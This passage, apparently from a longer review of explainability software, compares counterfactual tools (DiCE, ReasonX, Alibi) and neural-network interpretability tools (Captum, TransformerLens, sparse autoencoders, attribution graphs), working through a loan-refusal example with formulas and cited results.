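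Mothilal and colleagues tested the gradient method on four datasets about income, lending and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten per person. On one loan dataset, the numeric features varied up to eleven times as much as with methods that didn't reward variety. However, the counterfactuals also differed more from the person's original data.

Mothilal and colleagues also tried to measure what a reader could learn from the output, using a very simple program in place of the reader. The program was given one case and its counterfactuals, and it guessed the model's decision on new cases from whichever of these was closest. On the income data, with four counterfactuals, it scored 0.44 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.19 for LIME's surrogate model. LIME did better in one of the loan tests. This is decent evidence that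 a few counterfactuals contain a lot of information about the model near a case, though Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what people would learn from them.

### Settings that describe a person's circumstances

Three of DiCE's settings can carry facts about the applicant into the search.

- `features_to_vary` lists the features that may change. If the applicant can't reduce their debt, the developer leaves debt off the list. Only the bottom row of the loan table remains, and there is no counterfactual to find.
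- `permitted_range` sets limits on a feature's values. Suppose the applicant could pay off enough to get halfway from heavy to average debt, and the model scores that level at 0.47 with a middle income and 0.55 with a high one. The applicant would now need both changes, a smaller debt and a raise.
- `feature_weights` sets how hard each feature is to change. A heavier weight makes the search avoid a feature where it can. It can't create a route that doesn't exist, so no weight on debt would help this applicant, because every approval in the table requires less of it.

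DiCE's suggestions can change completely when the developer limits which features may vary. The tutorial's example is a married 29-year-old woman in a manual job, whom a model predicts to have a low income. With no limits, DiCE's first suggestion is a government job and being single. When only education and occupation may vary, the suggestions become a professional degree with a professional job, or a master's degree with a job in sales.

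If the user doesn't set the weights, DiCE derives them from the data. Its documentation page *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* gives an example in which the defaults treat changing one's working hours as about three times harder than changing one's age, because ages in the data are more spread out. How much people differ on a feature is a poor guide to how easily any one of them can change it. The page concedes that the result may sound odd, since nobody can change their age, and shows how to override the weights.

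The developer can also choose the wrong features. In *A Systematic Review on Model-agnostic XAI Libraries*, Darias, Díaz-Agudo and Recio-Garcia used DiCE on a model that predicts cervical cancer, and let it vary years of smoking, years of contraceptive use, pregnancies and sexual partners. One result was that the prediction would have changed if the woman had smoked for 24.7 years instead of 37 and had been pregnant only once. That may interest a doctor who wants to understand the model, but the patient can't act on it because all four features describe her past.

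Darias and colleagues nonetheless marked both DiCE and Alibi "No" for personalisation, which they defined as providing different explanations according to the user's requirements. By that definition the mark for DiCE looks wrong, since their own restricted search did this. The mark makes sense only if personalisation means that the software itself collects the user's requirements. DiCE doesn't, so somebody has to translate an applicant's constraint, such as "I can't work longer hours", into a line of Python.

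The same setting can also test whether heavy debt was *necessary* or *sufficient* for the refusal. It was necessary if DiCE finds a counterfactual when only debt may vary, and sufficient if DiCE finds none when everything except debt may vary. Both hold for the applicant. The test for sufficiency is weaker in practice, because random sampling may miss a counterfactual that exists.

### Links between features

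Each of these settings applies to one feature at a time, so they can't require age to rise when a person earns a degree. Mothilal and colleagues checked the income-data counterfactuals that changed a person's education and found that more than a third were impossible. Most of the impossible ones added a higher degree without increasing age. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half of the counterfactuals lowered their level of education.

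Even a limit relative to the person's own value is awkward to set in DiCE. An age of 20 may be reasonable in general, but not as a suggested change for someone who is 22. DiCE's tutorial leaves support for such limits to "a future release". A developer can instead write a new permitted range for each person, which is tedious but works.

For the loan applicant, the search might be missing the effect of income on debt. It holds debt at "heavy" while income rises, so it finds that a raise wouldn't reverse the decision. In practice, a better-paid applicant might pay off most of the debt within a few years and end up at 0.70.

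Mothilal and colleagues' remedy was to filter the counterfactuals after the search. The user lists pairs of features with the direction of cause and effect, and the software discards any counterfactual that changes a cause without the matching change in its effect. The search therefore wastes time on counterfactuals that are later discarded, and the filter may leave none. DiCE also includes a module that trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals under such constraints, which avoids this waste but requires training for each model.

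### Stating constraints in ReasonX

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that people use mainly by writing constraints. ReasonX works on decision trees. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions such as "debt is at most 20,000", and the user's constraints take the same form, so the software can solve them together. The constraints can compare the counterfactual with the real person (`CE.age >= F.age` means age can't fall) or link one feature to another, provided the relation is linear.

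Suppose the bank's model is a tree that approves anyone with at least a middle income and at most average debt, which matches all seven scored cells. An adviser enters the applicant's details and requires debt to stay the same. ReasonX returns "No answer". The adviser then drops that condition and requires income to stay the same instead, and ReasonX returns a region with a middle income and average or light debt. Because answers are also lists of conditions, the adviser can use this one in the next question, for instance to ask which part of the region a second model would also approve.

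A result of "no answer" is more informative in ReasonX than in DiCE, because ReasonX checks every path in the tree instead of sampling. The region is more useful than a single point because it shows how much room the applicant has. The adviser can also leave a detail blank, so a question about someone with heavy debt and an unspecified income covers everybody in the bottom row.

For a model that isn't a tree, ReasonX needs a surrogate tree, and its guarantees then apply to the surrogate rather than the original model. State and colleagues compared ReasonX with DiCE on 100 cases of income data. The nearest counterfactual from ReasonX was an average distance of 0.065 from the original case, against 0.82 or more for DiCE. But DiCE always found a counterfactual, while ReasonX found none for 4% of cases. The surrogate also agreed with the original model only 92% of the time, so some of ReasonX's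 close counterfactuals may fall just short of the original model's decision boundary. ReasonX can check for this by submitting up to 10,000 points from a region to the original model and reporting how many get the desired prediction.

State and colleagues' tool is currently used by developers, who type the constraints in Python. The researchers have not yet tested it with experts or lay people. They imagine a version that holds a conversation in ordinary language, but they haven't built one.

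### Anchors in Alibi

An anchor shows what would keep a decision the same rather than what would reverse it. It is a rule, such as "debt is heavy", that holds for the case and nearly guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. LIME's developers introduced anchors in 2018, partly because a LIME explanation doesn't show how far beyond the case it applies. Seldon's *Anchors* gives the example of the word "not" in film reviews, which LIME may score as positive in one review and negative in another. The anchor would be "not bad" in the first review and "not good" in the second, so the reader can see when each explanation applies.

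Two numbers describe an anchor. *Precision* is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. Alibi looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet a required precision, 0.95 by default. In the loan table, if the seven scored cells are equally common, the applicant's candidates are:

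| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Middle income | 1 of 3 | 3 of 7 |
| **Heavy debt** | **3 of 3** | **3 of 7** |
| Middle income and heavy debt | 1 of 1 | 1 of 7 |

Heavy debt wins, because it guarantees refusal at every listed income and covers more people than the longer rule.

Alibi can't try every rule when there are many features, so it uses a beam search, as AI Explainability 360's main rule learner does, and stops when it finds a rule that is precise enough. It estimates a rule's precision by holding the features in the rule fixed, filling in the others from the training data and querying the model.

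Querying the model takes most of the computation. Alibi treats the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem and uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to separate. It can only estimate a rule's precision, so it requires the precision to reach the threshold $t$ with high probability: $P(\text{prec}(A)\ge t)\ge 1-\delta$. A user can raise $t$, lower $\delta$, keep more candidates at each round or change the bins into which Alibi sorts numeric features. If the bins are too coarse for any rule to qualify, Alibi returns one that doesn't meet this requirement.

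A long anchor with small coverage often means that the case is close to the boundary between two decisions. An empty anchor means that the model predicts the same thing for almost everyone, and with such a model high precision can mislead. For one woman whom the cancer model classed as healthy, Darias and colleagues got the anchor "aged 31 or under and no sexually transmitted diseases", with a precision of 0.97 and coverage of 0.69. But only 6% of people in the data had cancer, and the models seldom predicted it. Going by the reported accuracy figures, a rule with no conditions would have had a precision of roughly 0.93 to 0.95. The two conditions therefore add very little, and a patient could easily mistake them for the reason she is well.

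The evidence on anchors is mixed. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) proves that the method gives meaningful results for text classifiers that add up a weight for each word, which is the easiest case. State and colleagues ran the method on the income data with a required precision of 0.95 and measured an average precision of 0.93 and coverage of 0.17. Rules from their surrogate tree had a precision of 0.98 and coverage of 0.69, but the tree gave a rule for only 70% of the cases, while the anchor method always gave one.

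### Alibi's other counterfactual methods

Alibi includes a basic counterfactual search with a simple loss function and its own version of the Contrastive Explanations Method. Its other two methods are more elaborate and address problems that DiCE does not solve.

The first problem is that a search can produce a combination of values that no real person has. Seldon's *CFProto* describes a method that adds two penalties to the usual ones for the prediction and the size of the change:

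$$\text{Loss} = c\,L_{\text{pred}} + \beta L_1 + L_2 + L_{AE} + L_{\text{proto}}.$$

$L_{AE}$ uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress typical data and rebuild it. It rebuilds odd cases badly, so a large error suggests that the counterfactual is unrealistic. $L_{\text{proto}}$ pulls the counterfactual towards a prototype of the desired class. With an encoder, the prototype is an average of compressed cases rather than a real person's record. Without one, Alibi can use a nearby real case. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) tested prototypes on handwritten digits and a table of breast-cancer measurements, and found that they made the search much faster and the results easier to interpret. $L_{\text{proto}}$ can even replace the prediction term. In Seldon's digit example, this made the search about 100 times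 faster because the software no longer had to query the model for every small change.

The other problem is that some limits depend on the person. Seldon's *CFRL* describes a method in which each request can set limits relative to the applicant's own values. For example, age may rise by up to 20 years, or education may go from high school to a bachelor's or master's degree but no further. The method can also return several different counterfactuals within those limits. It trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the model being explained gives its suggestion the desired prediction. The trained network can then answer whole batches of requests without a new search for each person. The method needs no access to the model's internals. The drawback is the preparation, which takes 100,000 training steps in Seldon's example for tables, on top of training an autoencoder.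 A bank with thousands of refusals a week could reasonably do that much training, but it is excessive for a developer with one puzzling case.

### Which counterfactual to show, and how long it lasts

The loan table has three approved cells, and a real model may have millions. All of them are valid counterfactuals, so whoever sets the weights chooses which ones the applicant sees. A bank could show only the changes that suit it without saying anything false. Showing several counterfactuals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mothilal and colleagues also worry that a long list may overwhelm people. In their test with the simple stand-in for a reader, most of the benefit came from the first two counterfactuals, which suggests a short list may be enough.

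They also thought it "problematic" to give people counterfactuals from different settings, and used the same weights for everyone. Equal treatment is a fair concern, but identical settings give useless advice to people in unusual circumstances. A sensible compromise is for the bank to fix the weights and let applicants state what they can't change.

Alibi's realism penalties only partly address the complaint about impossible inputs. They keep a counterfactual close to people who exist, and DiCE's k-d tree goes further by returning actual records, but an applicant may still be unable to make the changes needed to match a realistic borrower. A penalty that pulls counterfactuals towards typical approved customers can also make the required changes larger, since those customers tend to be far from the cut-off.

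The most serious objection for someone acting on the advice is that it can go out of date. Paying off a large debt takes years, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. State and colleagues simulated retraining by splitting the income data in half and training a small decision tree on each half. For a 61-year-old man whom both trees put in the low-income group, the smallest change that reversed the first tree's prediction was a capital gain of just over $5,095. The second tree required more than $5,119, so someone who had followed the first tree's advice exactly would have fallen about $24 short. Overshooting the target could also have failed, because the first tree put him back in the low-income group for gains between about $5,316 and $7,055.

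The smallest change is the most likely to fail after retraining, because it stops at the decision boundary and almost any retraining moves that boundary a little. DiCE users can reduce this risk somewhat by raising `stopping_threshold`, the minimum score that a counterfactual must reach. If the bank raises it from 0.50 to 0.65, average debt no longer qualifies and DiCE suggests light debt instead. That advice would still hold if the score dropped by 0.15, but the applicant would have to repay much more.

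ReasonX can look for changes that satisfy two models at once, but only if the bank already has the new model. State and colleagues cite a proposal by Ferrario and Loi (2022) to add earlier counterfactuals to the data when retraining, so that they are more likely to remain valid under the new model. A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. That would protect the applicant better than any change to the search, though the bank would bear the risk that its old model was wrong.

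## Captum and the tools for looking inside neural networks

DiCE uses a neural network's gradients to search for a counterfactual. Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, turns the gradients themselves into explanations, and it can also score the parts of a network between input and output. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues explain in *Captum* (2020) that its developers at Facebook (now Meta) wrote it partly because InterpretML, Alibi and similar toolkits gave PyTorch models too little support. Captum works on many kinds of networks, while a newer group of free tools focuses on language models. These tools are meant to show the intermediate steps by which a model reaches its next word.

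### Inputs, layers and neurons

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Captum can attribute a prediction to the network's inputs, as SHAP does, or to the neurons in a hidden layer. It can also score each input's effect through a single hidden neuron.

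Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* demonstrates all of this on a toy network with three inputs and three hidden neurons. For one case, with a reference input of zeros, the scores are:

| What Captum scores | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0 | −0.22 | −5.20 |
| Hidden neurons | 0 | −0.35 | −4.96 |
| Inputs, through the second hidden neuron only | +1.34 | 0 | −1.68 |

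The top row suggests that the first input has no effect. The bottom row shows that this input raises the output by 1.34 through the second hidden neuron, and the network's weights show that the third hidden neuron cancels the increase. A developer who doesn't check the hidden layer therefore can't distinguish an input with two large opposing effects from one the network doesn't use.

Captum reaches hidden layers through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen layer runs. The developer gives Captum the trained model and the layer to inspect, for example `LayerConductance(model, model.lin1)`. Captum attaches a hook to that layer, runs an input through the network, reads the layer's values and removes the hook. The developer doesn't have to rewrite the model, but does need a copy of it. For models the developer can only query, Captum includes LIME and Kernel SHAP.

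### Integrated gradients

The function $f = x_1 x_2$ equals 6 at the point (2, 3). Its gradient there is (3, 2), so a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output by three times that amount. This gradient is the simplest attribution in Captum, where it is called "saliency". It describes the effect of small changes well, but it doesn't divide the output of 6 between the two inputs. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output.

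Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, fixes the total by following a straight line from a reference input $b$ to the case $x$ and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

From the reference (0, 0), the line runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, and the other way round, so

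$$\phi_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3.$$

From the reference (1, 0), the line runs through $(1+\alpha, 3\alpha)$, and

$$\phi_1 = 1\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad \phi_2 = 3\int_0^1 (1+\alpha)\,d\alpha = 4.5.$$

Both splits add up to 6 because the function is zero at both references. As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the reference, which Captum calls completeness. Checking the total therefore cannot show which reference is right. Kokhlikyan and colleagues leave that choice to the user and say it needs care.

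Captum's guide suggests that a baseline of zeros will do for many tasks, but it can be a bad choice. In an image, zero usually means black, so the factor $(x_i - b_i)$ gives every black pixel a score of zero even if the network recognised a dark shape. For a bank, zeros would describe someone with no income and no debt, an odd person to compare an applicant with.

Suppose the bank's model is smooth, and that between the four loan-table cells used for SHAP its score changes in proportion to income and debt. Integrated gradients, starting from the low-income, average-debt reference, gives the applicant +0.125 for income and −0.175 for debt. These match the Shapley values, though the two methods can disagree on more complicated functions. The plain gradient at the applicant's position is −0.25 for each step of debt, and paying off one step would raise the score by 0.25, to 0.60. The plain gradient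 is the cruder method, but it would be more useful to an applicant planning what to do next.

Captum can't calculate the integral exactly for a real network, so it samples the gradient at points along the line. With four evenly spaced points, beginning at the reference (0, 0), each input in the example would get 2.25 instead of 3. Captum reports the total shortfall, here 1.5, as a "convergence delta". The user can shrink it by adding points, but the calculation then takes longer. With 2,990 points, Kokhlikyan and colleagues needed 42 seconds to explain one prediction from an image network on a single graphics processor, and 15 seconds on eight.

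Captum also has two scores for attributions. Infidelity compares them with how the output responds when the input changes, and maximum sensitivity measures how much they change when the input shifts slightly. Kokhlikyan and colleagues calculated both for the words in six short film reviews. Infidelity was 0.00 every time and sensitivity was at most 0.05, so the explanations were stable, although a stable explanation may still use an unsuitable reference.

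### Tests of whether attributions depend on training

Gradient methods often produce persuasive pictures. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the coloured pixels trace a bird, most people will conclude that the network relied on the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such pictures would appear even if the network had learned nothing.

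"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of explanation methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. The second trains a network on data with shuffled labels, so that there is no real pattern to learn. An explanation of what a network has learned ought to change a great deal in both cases.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, did change. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the layers nearest the output became random. Maps from integrated gradients still looked much like the original picture, because multiplying by $(x_i-b_i)$ puts the image's outline on the map whatever the weights are. People who judged those maps by eye would have found them convincing even though the network couldn't recognise anything.

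Captum offers all of these methods through nearly identical commands, so a developer can switch to one that failed by changing a single word. The developer can also repeat the first test by randomising the weights in a copy of the network and running the same attribution again. If the result barely changes, it can't show what the network learned. A result that does change meets only a minimum standard, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong about them.

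### Attributing generated text to parts of a prompt

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents new Captum functions that attribute the generated text to parts of the prompt. Its example prompt is about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends with "His personal interests include".

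The user chooses what counts as a unit, which can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence, or a blank in a template, such as the name, city, state, occupation or pronoun. Tokens are the easiest choice but often a poor one. If the software replaces "Palm" and leaves "Coast", the prompt may name a city that doesn't exist. SHAP has the same problem with impossible inputs. Some tokens are only parts of words, as when a model splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". As in SHAP, the user can also group linked units, such as a city and its state.

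Each unit needs a substitute, and Miglani and colleagues recommend a natural one, such as Seattle for Palm Coast or "doctor" for "lawyer". The user can also supply a list of names for the software to draw from. By default, Captum explains the text that the model is most likely to produce, but it can explain any text the user types in, using the model's log-probability for that text.

For the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", sampled Shapley values gave these scores:

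| Unit | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| His | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

Because these scores are logarithms, Palm Coast's +1.08 means that the city made golf almost three times as likely. The name and pronoun together add 0.69 for golf, which doubles its probability, and subtract 0.71 for cooking, which halves it. Miglani and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a bias, and a developer would want to follow it up. But the evidence is weaker for cooking than for golf, because the probability of "cooking" is calculated after the model has already written "playing golf, hiking, and". The cooking scores therefore concern Dave's third hobby after two outdoor ones. A developer testing whether the model associates men with cooking should explain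 "cooking" on its own.

Another test measured how each of four worked examples in a prompt affected a model's judgment of a film review. All four made the correct answer, "Positive", less likely, and the only positive example reduced its likelihood the most. A developer who saw this might reasonably delete the examples, although the test covered only one review.

Gradient methods need an extra step for text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Captum computes gradients for the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model and adds them up to get one score per token. Miglani and colleagues concentrate on altering the prompt instead, partly because a reader can check the resulting explanation by making the same change and running the model.

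If a bank used a language model to write the applicant's refusal letter, Captum could show that the word "heavy" in the prompt led to the sentence about debt. That would explain the letter, but explaining the 0.35 from the scoring model would take a separate analysis.

Prompt attribution is still under development. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.8.0 improved it and added influence functions, which score training examples instead of features. The next version, 0.9.0, requires Python 3.10 or later. Captum Insights, a visual tool that let people pick cases and methods and see the results, has had no support since 0.8.0, so people now use Captum almost entirely by writing code.

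### Recording and replacing internal activity

A score for "Dallas" in a prompt doesn't show what the model did with the word. To find out, researchers need the model's activations, the values it calculates between the prompt and the answer. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position.

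TransformerLens gives researchers a standard way to access all of these values. Its `run_with_cache` command runs a prompt and returns the prediction and the activations. Researchers can also replace activations during a run. For example, they can record a layer's activations on a prompt about Oakland and insert them into a run on a prompt about Dallas. If the model then names the capital of California, the inserted activations probably carried information about the state. This goes further than attribution because the researcher changes the supposed cause and observes the effect.

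TransformerLens used to support few models because its developers had to rewrite each type of model within the library. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, which attaches standard hooks to the original model code without changing it. Version 2.0 covered about two dozen families of models. Version 3.0, from April 2026, covers 48 architectures and 9,000 models, including some that combine text with images. According to its documentation, TransformerLens now supports more than 50 architecture families.

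The older loader adjusted a model's weights in ways that made its internals easier to analyse. TransformerBridge does this only if the user turns on a compatibility mode. The adjustments shouldn't affect predictions, but they do change activations, so a researcher who repeats an old experiment after upgrading may record different numbers.

nnsight, which began at Northeastern University, does a similar job for any PyTorch model. The researcher opens a "trace" and writes ordinary Python that reads or changes internal values, and nnsight carries out those instructions while the model runs. With the setting `remote=True`, the model runs on the computers of the National Deep Inference Fabric. *NNsight and NDIF* describes how this service lets many researchers share the same hardware and models. That matters because a model with tens of billions of weights won't fit on a laptop, however easy the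 library is to use.

### Sparse autoencoders

Activations are hard to interpret, even with access to all of them. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of values, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept. They call these entries "features", but that word usually means a model's inputs, so "internal features" is clearer.

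If $h$ is the list of activations at one place in the model, the autoencoder calculates

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $z$ holds the internal features, $\hat h$ is an attempt to rebuild $h$ from them, and $\sigma$ prevents negative values. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise the rebuilding error, usually with a penalty on the size of $z$ that keeps most entries at zero. Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 activations at each position in a layer. An autoencoder with 32 times as many internal features, a common ratio, would have 73,728.

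SAELens, described in *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, is the main library for training and loading these autoencoders. Users can download a trained autoencoder or train a new one. The Decode Research documentation lists the training choices, including the model, the place in it to read from and the rule that keeps $z$ sparse. One rule, "topk", keeps a fixed number of the largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero.

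Internal features come without names, so researchers label each one by running the autoencoder over a large collection of text and looking at the passages where the feature's entry is highest. If those passages all contain the end of a plural subject, as in "the keys", the researchers use that as the label. Neuronpedia, a free website, displays these passages and the words that each feature makes more likely.

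A sensible label doesn't prove that the model learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and still got internal features that seemed interpretable, much as Adebayo's team got convincing maps from random image networks. Neuronpedia's 2026 updates include SynthSAEBench, a SAELens benchmark that partly addresses this problem. Its artificial data has 16,000 known features, so researchers can check whether an autoencoder finds the right ones, but it can't show whether real models are built the same way.

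### An attribution graph, step by step

An attribution graph is meant to link a model's internal features into a chain from prompt to answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) turned it into a free library, *circuit-tracer*, and tried it on Gemma-2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To reach the right answer, Austin, the model seems to need to identify the state as Texas first, since the prompt never mentions it.

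1. *Build a replacement model.* The software swaps the model's MLPs for transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what comes out of an MLP from what goes in. Hanna and colleagues used a cross-layer version with 2.5 million internal features, in which each one can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.
2. *Run the prompt.* The software records which internal features are active. It copies the attention patterns from the original model and holds them fixed. Wherever the transcoders are inaccurate, it adds an "error node" that makes up the difference, so the replacement gives exactly the same answer as the original on this prompt.
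3. *Choose the outputs to explain.* By default, these are the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if they account for 95% of the probability.
4. *Calculate the arrows.* With attention fixed, each internal feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. An arrow from source $s$ to target $t$ has the strength $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, the source's activity times the weight between them. If a Dallas feature had an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a Texas feature, the arrow would be 2.
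5. *Prune.* The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the most influential parts.
6. *Label and group.* A person reads example passages for the remaining internal features, names them and gathers similar ones into "supernodes".
7. *Test.* The researcher changes some internal features in the original model and checks whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The pruning step counts indirect influence as well as direct. The software makes all the strengths positive and scales them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the table of scaled strengths, total influence is

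$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers single arrows, the second covers paths of two arrows, and so on. Suppose Dallas supplies 0.6 of Texas's input, Texas supplies 0.5 of Austin's, and Dallas also supplies 0.2 of Austin's directly. Dallas's influence on Austin is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

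Hanna and colleagues labelled the Dallas graph by hand and found a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. Their annotated copy on Neuronpedia has 26 selected nodes. They sorted 19 of these into five groups, including "Texas" and "capital".

For the test, they made a second graph about Oakland and found its California features. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original strength. On a slightly reworded prompt, Austin had been the most likely answer at 44%. After the change, Sacramento was the most likely at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%. So the model does seem to represent the state as a step towards finding the capital. But multipliers of −4 and 10 are far outside normal use, so the test is better evidence that the internal features can control the answer than that they usually do.

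Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got a similar result on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so even in this successful case it would be a simplification to say that the model worked out the state first.

### What the replacement model leaves out

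The largest omission is attention. The software copies the attention patterns instead of explaining them, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs as "essentially useless" for prompts like one they gave Haiku, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to internal features for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945.

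Researchers at Fudan University have since extended the method. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents their graphs, which include nodes for attention as well as for MLPs. Neuronpedia currently offers these graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

Error nodes are another gap, because they have no explanation. When Ameisen's team scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit internal features that stayed inactive, even when the model gave its answer because something switched one of them off.

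The replacement may reach the same answer as the original model by a different method. Without error nodes or fixed attention, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Adding these corrections makes the answers match, but the mechanisms may still differ. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and found that the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. They also compared the graph's measure of one internal feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The correlation was 0.72, which is high enough for the graph to suggest experiments but too low for it to replace them.

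Attribution graphs may give an incomplete picture of how language models add. Some researchers have evidence that the models represent numbers along a spiral and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show lookup tables, with internal features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". According to a review on Neuronpedia, which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, transcoders can break up this kind of geometric structure, and each graph covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but finding the model's general method for addition requires comparing many graphs.

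### How much a person has to interpret

Even after pruning, the graphs can take a lot of reading. One graph for an invented acronym had 55 nodes at the default setting, and a fuller version had 236. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways to group the nodes automatically, but none covered all their cases. They also thought human labels were more reliable than machine-generated ones.

Human labels can also be wrong. The researchers mislabelled several internal features for addition. They could discover the mistake by checking every possible sum, but there is no such check for a concept such as "refusing a harmful request". The concepts people want may also not exist as single units. For example, across twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no internal feature was active every time.

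This work limits how many explanations anyone can produce. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes clustering nodes to reduce the labelling, and Neuronpedia supplies labels written by a language model. Even so, human experts still drew the final diagrams in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that handles images. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they used their own judgment to simplify the graphs further for publication. A tidy diagram with five boxes is therefore a selected success, and its arrows are a hypothesis unless an experiment supports them.

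### Supported models and likely users

The calculation is now quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for one with 14 billion weights, with each graph limited to 7,500 internal features. The free version of Google Colab can handle Gemma-2 2B.

circuit-tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion. The Gemma-3 models need nnsight, and the others can use TransformerLens, which is faster. That listing belongs to version 0.5.0 of the Python package, which someone uploaded from a copy of the project and not from its main repository, so a cautious user would install from the original. For sparse autoencoders the choice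 is wider. In 2026 Neuronpedia hosts sets for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, among others.

All these models have weights that anyone can download. Only the owner of a closed model can apply the same methods to it, as Anthropic did with Haiku. A bank that rents a closed model can still use Captum to attribute the model's answers to parts of the prompt, if the supplier reveals the probabilities, but it can't draw an attribution graph.

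Captum's developers say they wrote it mainly for people who build models and for interpretability researchers. They also suggest that engineers who run models in live products could use it to tell customers why they are seeing a particular film recommendation. The tools for language-model internals have a narrower audience. People can create graphs on Neuronpedia without writing code, and had made more than 7,000 by the time of the review, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface takes some time to learn. A developer might use a graph to find out why a model keeps making a certain mistake, and a safety researcher might look for reasoning that the model's answer doesn't reveal.

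These tools are of little use to a loan officer and even less to an applicant. If the bank's scoring model were a neural network, Captum could give the applicant the same sort of numbers as SHAP, and they would depend on the reference in the same way. Attribution to hidden neurons would add detail that only the bank's developers could act on.

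## What the toolkits cover and whether they agree

Most of the libraries described so far began with one method or one type of model, so a developer who wants several kinds of explanation has to combine libraries. DALEX and OmniXAI instead offer many methods through one set of commands.

### DALEX and OmniXAI

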